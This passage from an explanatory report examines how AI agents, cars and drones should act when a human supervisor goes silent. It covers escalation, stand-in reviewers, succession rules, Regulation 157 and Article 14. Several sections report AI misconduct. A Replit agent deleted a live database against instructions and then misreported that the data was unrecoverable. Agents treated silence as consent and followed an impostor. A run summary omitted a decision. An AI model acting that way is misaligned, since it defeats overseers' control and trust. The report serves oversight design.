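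An agent that gets no answer in time can escalate the question. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system that does this for teams of agents. An agent that can't go on without an answer records what it asked, whom it asked and how long it will wait. Unrelated work continues. Before the wait begins, the system checks that the recipient isn't already waiting for the agent that is asking, since neither could then continue. If time runs out, the question can go to the agent's superior, which is also an agent, along with the original goal and the evidence so far. The superior can ask again, give the missing work to another agent, or change the plan so that the work is no longer needed.

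The question stays open until somebody deals with it. A time-out can start the escalation but never counts as consent, whereas the 40-second time-out in the attack on Hugging Face did.

Li and colleagues did not test this mechanism separately, since no version of their system ran without the time-outs. Their team of agents solved 74% of 117 planning problems in a simulated version of the game Minecraft, compared with 61% for a single agent. Without superiors to review the results, the team solved 62%, so review seems to matter. But adding a supervising agent does not always improve results. In another comparison on the same problems, agents that worked side by side without exchanging messages solved 70%, while a team under a central coordinator solved 49%. Each arrangement had only one run.

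Escalation from agent to agent also has a limit, because the top agent reports to a person, and that person may be the one who isn't answering.

### A stand-in for the absent human

Another design puts a second model in the human's place. Grabowski (2026), in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine*, describes a system in which agents write software from specifications and must request permission to change certain parts of a project. In the ordinary mode, these requests wait for the human, and three of Grabowski's runs ended with two, nine and six waiting. In the unsupervised mode, a reviewer model answers them between rounds of work.

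The stand-in can accept or reject a request as written but not reword it, and it leaves the request open if its own stated confidence is below 0.6. It can't change the project's goal or any part the human has marked as protected. It also can't override the automatic checks, which use fixed rules and no AI. When the human returns, they keep or reverse each of the stand-in's decisions. If they reverse a decision, the project can't pass its checks until the agents have undone the work that relied on it.

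Grabowski tried both modes once, on a program that lets a player guess a number.

| | Ordinary mode | Unsupervised mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Tests the agents wrote | 130 | 229 |
| Left for the human | One request to answer | One decision by the stand-in to review |

This demonstration provides little evidence about whether stand-ins decide well. The same model played every role, so the stand-in may have shared the blind spots of the agents it was judging. The unsupervised run also finished after a single round, so the stand-in never did its main job of answering requests between rounds. Its only decision was to approve a change that another part of the program depended on.

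The summary at the end of the run omitted that decision, and only a later check revealed it. Grabowski has since fixed this fault, but it shows how much the design depends on a complete record, because people can't reverse a decision they don't know about.

Review afterwards also works only if the action can still be reversed. Grabowski reasons that, at worst, a wrong answer wastes the work built on it. That is an acceptable risk in a guessing game, but not with something like the letter to Brezhnev, which nobody could take back.

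### Only what somebody can undo

A more cautious design lets an agent keep working while its user is away, but only on reversible steps. It may draft an email but not send it, or change a copy of a database but not the original. The agent leaves irreversible steps until the user returns and approves them.

A written instruction is not enough to enforce this. Yan and colleagues recount how, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that nobody could recover the data. If the agent had been able to reach only a copy, disobeying would have done much less damage. Yan and colleagues regard permissions and separate working environments as the first line of defence, with human takeover for failures these don't prevent.

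None of the experiments here compares an agent restricted in this way with an unrestricted one. The restriction suits office work, where a delayed email seldom hurts anybody, but it suits emergencies less well because doing nothing may cause irreversible harm. On Piper Alpha, an agent that could only draft an evacuation order would not have helped the men in the galley.

### A silent supervisor and a false one

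When a supervisor doesn't answer, the agent still has a legitimate supervisor, and the limits that supervisor set still apply. If somebody has usurped the supervisor's place, for example by stealing a password and sending orders in the supervisor's name, the agent does receive direction, but those orders carry no authority.

An agent whose supervisor is silent can reasonably continue within its limits, ask again or escalate. If it instead suspects that new orders come from an impostor, it should stop acting on them until it reaches, through another channel, somebody it has reason to trust. Asking again through the same channel is pointless because the impostor will reply.

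Silence can also make it easier for an impostor to take over. An agent that has waited an hour for an answer may accept one from whoever offers it first, much as OpenAI's agents followed PHASEONE. If a time-out passes questions to somebody else, its designers therefore have to decide in advance who that can be.

Letting an agent disregard orders it considers illegitimate is also risky, because it can use that judgement to avoid orders it merely finds inconvenient. It is safer to let an agent that suspects an order is illegitimate stop and report, but not take charge. Even this is risky in an emergency, since anyone who can make the agent doubt its supervisor can halt its work.

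None of the experiments by Wang, Yan, Li, Grabowski or Ojewale and their colleagues covers an agent whose supervisor is giving directions when an emergency begins and then falls silent. The manager in Wang's experiment always comes back eventually, and the supervisor in Yan's is present throughout. A test modelled on the airline captains' simulated collapses could stop the supervisor's messages halfway through a simulated emergency and, in some runs, replace them with an impostor's. It could record whether each agent noticed, what it did next, and whether it gave back control when the real supervisor returned.

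## Designs for a supervisor who stops answering

An organisation can decide before a crisis what its people and machines will do if the supervisor stops answering. The table compares five designs for this, and an organisation can use several at once.

| Design | What triggers it | Who or what then acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and limits given in advance | Events that the orders did not foresee | The subordinate, using their own judgement | The subordinate misreads the aim, or has never practised deciding alone. |
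| Permission to act unless countermanded | The subordinate announces a plan and hears no objection | The subordinate | An absent supervisor "approves" everything. |
| A named deputy with a succession rule | A stated event, such as two unanswered calls | The deputy | One accident disables both people, or both give orders at once. |
| Stop authority for juniors | Somebody sees danger | Whoever sees it | Nobody dares to use it, or stopping is itself dangerous. |
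| A programmed default | A lost signal or an expired time-out | The machine | The trigger doesn't work, or the default doesn't suit the situation. |

### Goals and limits given in advance

Under mission command, a commander tells a subordinate what to achieve, why it matters, what forces are available and which limits apply. The subordinate chooses the method. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that supplies can cross that evening. Her radio fails, and she then sees the supply column heading for a ford two miles away. She will stay at the bridge unless she knows the reason for the order, which would let her move to the ford.

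The idea developed in the Prussian army during the nineteenth century. Helmuth von Moltke, its chief of staff, thought that commanders could not rely on any plan beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. In the German tradition, an officer on the spot could depart from an order that no longer fit the situation, but had to justify doing so afterwards. Under the German army's 1933 manual, inaction was a worse fault than a wrong decision. The guard at Waterfall faced nearly the opposite expectation, because drivers wanted him to call them before he braked.

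Historians question how widely the German army practised mission command. Prince Frederick Charles, who commanded one of the Prussian armies at Königgrätz in 1866, attacked too early and without authorisation. Admirers of mission command often cite the victory over Austria there, but the Prussians might have lost if the crown prince's army had arrived an hour later. Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions in the Second World War, found that junior commanders rarely acted independently. Senior officers exceeded their orders more often, which Sigg attributed partly to ambition and rivalry.

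Sigg also cites a training document from 1944 that put obedience to orders at 95% and departures from them at 5%. This is weak evidence against mission command. A subordinate needs the freedom to depart from an order only when the order no longer fits, which may well happen about 5% of the time. The document may also describe what instructors wanted rather than what officers did.

Between the world wars, German military writers argued over whether radio made independent subordinates less necessary. Sigg found that better communications did let commanders supervise more closely. Like the directed student teams in the military simulation, closely supervised subordinates may then cope worse when the radio fails.

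AI agents present a further problem because they often pass work on to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If one agent slightly misreads a goal and passes it down a chain of agents, the error can spread without any of them questioning it. The paper proposes that agents challenge an ambiguous request or ask a human about it. That only works if somebody answers, so the limits given in advance need to include what the agent should do if nobody does.

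### Acting unless the supervisor objects

The US Navy uses a method it calls command by negation. The officer commanding a group of ships puts someone else in charge of, say, air defence. That person reports what they intend to do and goes ahead unless the senior officer forbids it.

Command by negation suits an overloaded supervisor. If nine proposals in ten are fine, the supervisor has to respond to only one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues note that designers need to establish how many AI agents one person can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes. This approach should raise that number. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars would not have had to queue for confirmation, but nobody would have checked the hardest junctions.

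Going ahead unless the supervisor objects works badly when the supervisor is absent. If Kissinger had left a note by Nixon's bed saying that the alert would go out at 11.41pm unless Nixon objected, Kissinger could not have known from Nixon's silence whether he agreed or hadn't read the note. An OpenAI agent made the mistake of treating silence as approval when it gave its peers 40 seconds to veto a plan.

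One fix is to start the countdown only after the supervisor has shown some sign of having read the proposal. This addresses absence but not approval fatigue. The organisation can also restrict the method to reversible actions and require explicit approval for all others. Tomašev and colleagues also want tighter control over irreversible tasks.

### A deputy who knows when to take over

A succession rule has to name a deputy, which is the easy part, and state what event puts the deputy in charge, what the deputy may decide, and how the original supervisor gets the job back. The airlines' two-challenge rule covers all of this for a cockpit with two qualified pilots.

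A rule that passes command to a deputy should depend on something the deputy can observe, such as the manager giving no order within five minutes of an explosion. A rule that applies "if the manager is incapacitated" forces the deputy to judge the manager's state of mind. On Piper Alpha, the five-minute rule would have passed command to a deputy at about 10.05pm, a quarter of an hour before the fireball. The deputy would still have faced smoke on the helicopter deck and had no rehearsed plan, but would have known that the decision was theirs.

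An automatic trigger is less suitable where a mistaken takeover would do great harm. The 25th Amendment therefore relies on the vice-president and cabinet to judge whether the president is unable to serve, rather than transferring power after a set number of unanswered calls. This protects the country from someone seizing power just because the president didn't respond in time, but it makes the process slow and politically difficult to use.

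An accident that stops the supervisor from giving direction may stop the deputy too, particularly if they work in the same building. None of Piper Alpha's senior managers survived. A deputy onshore would have been safe but could not have told the crew anything, because the platform's communications were gone. An organisation may therefore need one deputy nearby and another at a distance.

A supervisor who has only lost contact may also keep giving orders to whoever can still hear them, unaware that someone else has taken over. Computer engineers have a well-developed solution to this problem for databases, which they often copy across several machines, with one machine directing the rest. The machine in charge sends a regular signal. If the signal stops for a set time, another machine requests votes from the others and takes over if it gets a majority. Each new leader attaches a higher number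 to its orders than the previous leader did. If the old leader reconnects and sends an order with its lower number, the other machines reject the order and the old leader steps down.

People can copy the numbering by logging each handover and announcing it to everyone with its time. Subordinates then follow whoever took command most recently under the rule. The vote is harder to copy, because a crew working in smoke can't hold one. A succession list agreed in advance selects a new leader faster, but it can't guarantee that only one person believes they are in command.

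### Letting juniors stop the work

Stop authority lets whoever sees a danger make one decision, which is to stop the work. In a well-known example from Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, then stops unless the leader has dealt with the fault. The worker doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the line stops even if the leader never comes.

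Workers may still hesitate. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of an authority gradient to AI and suggest that agents trained to please people and follow instructions may be reluctant to challenge or refuse a request. They argue for this but don't measure how often it happens. A manager can reduce this reluctance in human workers by promising beforehand not to punish a mistaken stop, and then keeping the promise after an expensive one.

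The junior also needs a way to carry out a stop. An employee with the right to stop an AI agent but no access to the account it runs on has what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls an illusion of control.

Even a junior who can stop the work needs to know when stopping is safe. A nurse may prevent a disaster by halting an operation before the first cut, but halting it halfway leaves the patient with an open wound. Toyota's assembly line stops at a point where every worker has finished a step.

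Stop authority also can't replace a missing instruction. The men in Piper Alpha's galley were already waiting, and they needed somebody to tell them to leave.

### A car that gets no answer from its driver

Rules for machines can be the most exact, because a designer has to write down every number. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets such rules for automated lane keeping, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver does something else. The regulation allows the system at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

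When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it sends the driver a "transition demand", a request to take over. If the problem is expected, such as a motorway exit, the system must send the demand early enough that the car could stop in time if the driver did nothing. It must send the demand for an unexpected problem, such as roadworks, as soon as it detects the problem.

The request begins with a light and either a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's built-in screens stops. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include something the driver can feel. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving. It may slow down but may not stop unless road conditions require it.

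If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, though no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130km/h, it travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. During the manoeuvre, it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130km/h at that rate takes about nine seconds and 160 metres. A severe fault in the car or the system can start the manoeuvre at once.

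Gaube and colleagues use the word "handover" for a human taking over from an AI system that has failed or reached its limits, and stress that the human must understand the situation first. A driver who has been watching a film may grab the wheel before looking at the road. The regulation partly deals with this. If the driver responds to the request just by taking the wheel, the system may hand over only if it also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking ahead or in the mirrors.

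The car must also check that the driver is available before it needs them to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must send the transition demand. If the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car sends the demand directly.

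These checks are much harder for a limp body to satisfy than the pedal at Waterfall, but they may not be faster. By the regulation's figures, a driver who passes out just after showing two signs of alertness could go 45 seconds before the car issues its demand, and at least ten more before it begins to stop. On the railway, 68 seconds was enough for a train at full power to reach the bend. A car can tolerate a similar delay because it keeps steering and monitoring traffic, so designers should set the waiting time according to how well the machine can manage during the wait.

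The manoeuvre's obvious weakness is where the car may stop. The car must aim for the least risky place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder, but only systems approved for more than 60km/h have to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. Others may stop in a lane of traffic. Once stationary, the car keeps its hazard lights on and doesn't move again until a person drives it, so if the driver is unconscious, somebody else has to notice.

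Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. These cars have nobody in the driving seat, so help has to come from remote staff, who may have many other cars to attend to, as Waymo's did.

### A drone that ignored its own default

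Operators control drones through a radio link, so designers have to plan for losing that link. According to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, a drone that loses the link generally hovers or circles for a while as it tries to reconnect. If that fails, it flies home or ends its flight where it is.

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, from its base at Patuxent River, Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off the operators lost contact with it, FlightGlobal (2010) reported. Its software should have brought it back to base, but it flew 23 miles north and north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC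 airspace* (2010) reported it flew unguided for more than half an hour.

The navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds, without naming a source, that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, causing it to abandon the routine.

If that is right, the design's weak point was its test for whether the supervisor had come back. One stray command cancelled the default although nobody had regained control. A safer rule would keep the default running until the aircraft and the operator had exchanged several messages and each had confirmed receiving the other's. Engineers would also have to test the rule on a link that cuts in and out, not only on one that is fully on or off.

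The navy recovered the Fire Scout because it had another ground control station. The operators moved there, restored the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby airfield. In the meantime, the helicopter broadcast a code that signalled lost contact to air traffic controllers, and the navy talked to the aviation authorities. The Register recounts that a Reaper, a larger armed drone, also failed to follow its safety routine over Afghanistan, that its operators could not regain control, and that a US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

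Which default a drone has may matter less than whether the drone follows it. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively asked 12 retired air traffic controllers to manage simulated traffic over a busy part of southern California, with one drone among the airliners. In some runs the drone lost its link and turned for home after one minute, in others it turned after eight minutes, and in others it kept to its planned course. Each run lasted 17 minutes, and each controller saw every version twice.

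Controllers let aircraft get too close about 0.6 times per run on average. The rate was highest, at 0.83, when the drone turned back after one minute, but the differences between versions could have been due to chance. So could the differences in workload and in how efficiently traffic moved. With only 12 controllers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The simulated drone always did what its software specified, and the controllers knew in general what drones do after losing a link, whereas the Fire Scout followed no procedure that a controller could have looked up.

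Predictability was a problem for real controllers too. GAO found in 2012 that the authorities had not finished standardising lost-link procedures. Each permit to fly had its own procedure, so controllers had to consult a copy to learn what a particular drone would do.

### How long should a machine wait?

A ten-second wait suits a car and a 30-minute wait suits OpenAI's responders, but neither figure is much help in designing a different system. A simple calculation with invented figures shows what the waiting time depends on.

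An automated system raises an alert and asks its supervisor whether to stop. The alert is real with probability p = 0.1. If it is real, continuing costs L = $10,000 a minute. If it is false, stopping costs C = $50,000. Any answer the supervisor gives is correct.

1. Stopping now costs (1 − p)C on average, because the stop is wasted only if the alert is false. That is 0.9 × $50,000 = $45,000.
2. Waiting one more minute costs pL on average, because the delay does harm only if the alert is real. That is 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000.
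3. An answer saves the cost of a needless stop if the alert is false. If the alert is real, the system stops, as it would have done anyway. An answer is therefore worth (1 − p)C, or $45,000 on average.
4. If the chance of an answer in the next minute is h, waiting pays while h × (1 − p)C is more than pL. So h must be greater than pL ÷ ((1 − p)C), which is $1,000 ÷ $45,000, or about 0.022.

If a supervisor always has a 0.1 chance per minute of answering, that chance is well above that threshold, so the system should wait until the supervisor answers. Wang and colleagues also made the unrealistic assumption that their procurement manager's chance of answering stays constant.

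Now suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the supervisor is absent and will never answer. Otherwise they answer at a rate of 0.1 a minute, so the probability that a supervisor who is present stays silent for t minutes is e^(−0.1t). After t silent minutes,

chance that the supervisor is present = 0.8e^(−0.1t) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.1t)).

The chance per minute of an answer, h, is 0.1 times the chance that the supervisor is present. It falls to the threshold when the chance of presence is 0.022 ÷ 0.1, or about 0.22. At that point e^(−0.1t) = 1/14, so t = 10 × ln 14, or about 26 minutes. Because h keeps falling after that, there is no reason to wait longer.

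| Minutes of silence | Chance that the supervisor is absent | Chance per minute of an answer | Average cost if this is the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.080 | $45,000 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.060 | $29,300 |
| 20 | 65% | 0.035 | $24,800 |
| 26 | 77% | 0.023 | $24,300 |
| 30 | 83% | 0.017 | $24,400 |
| 60 | 99% | 0.001 | $29,100 |

Any deadline between 20 and 30 minutes costs within about $500 of the best one, but a system with no deadline that waited through an eight-hour night would cost about $113,000 on average.

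A risk of irreversible harm can mean that the system should stop without waiting for an answer. Suppose a real alert also carries a 1% chance each minute of destroying records worth $5 million. That adds $50,000 a minute to L and raises the threshold to about 0.13. The chance of an answer is 0.08 at the start, which is below the threshold, so the system should stop immediately. With the other figures unchanged, it should stop immediately whenever L exceeds $36,000 a minute. If the irreversible step has a known time, such as a batch of payments that leaves at 5pm, the system can hold that step at 4.59pm and carry on with the rest.

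The deadline should be later when stopping is dangerous, but it grows more slowly than the cost of a needless stop. If that cost rises from $50,000 to $500,000, the deadline only doubles, from 26 minutes to about 52, because by then the supervisor is almost certainly absent and waiting longer would gain little. When stopping is worse than the fault itself, as it would be for a helicopter in mid-air, no deadline makes it a good default. The designer then needs a safer default action, such as circling or flying home.

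The system can also call a deputy while it waits, so that two people might answer. A call disrupts far less than a stop, so it should come much earlier, perhaps after five minutes.

The calculation treats the supervisor's silence as unrelated to whether the alert is real, but several of the cases suggest that a real emergency can itself silence the supervisor. On Piper Alpha, the explosion that caused the emergency also cut the communications. Where this can happen, each silent minute makes the alert more likely to be real and an answer less likely, so the deadline should be shorter than 26 minutes. In this example, stopping at once is justified if the probability that the alert is real is above about 29%.

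### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include some used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

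Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the organisation that will use it, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, and resist the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

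None of this applies yet. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, start on 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

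Article 14 gives powers to an overseer who is assumed to be present, and doesn't directly deal with one who doesn't respond. It sets no time limit for an answer, requires no deputy, and doesn't specify what a system should do when a question goes unanswered. Regulation 157, which covers a much narrower kind of machine, specifies how long the system must wait and what it must do if no one responds.

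Other parts of the Act come closer to addressing a supervisor who stops answering. An explanatory passage in its preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override, and for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint such people. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one way a provider may make a system robust.

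The Act requires effective human oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use". A regulator could argue that a system fails this requirement if it keeps working for hours after its overseer has gone home, and that a provider therefore needs some sort of time-out wherever an overseer might be missing. A provider could reply that it supplied a working stop button and that staffing is the customer's responsibility. No court has chosen between these readings, since the duty has not yet taken effect. Providers that don't want to depend on the outcome can follow the approach Regulation 157 takes for cars and state how long the system will wait and what it will do next.
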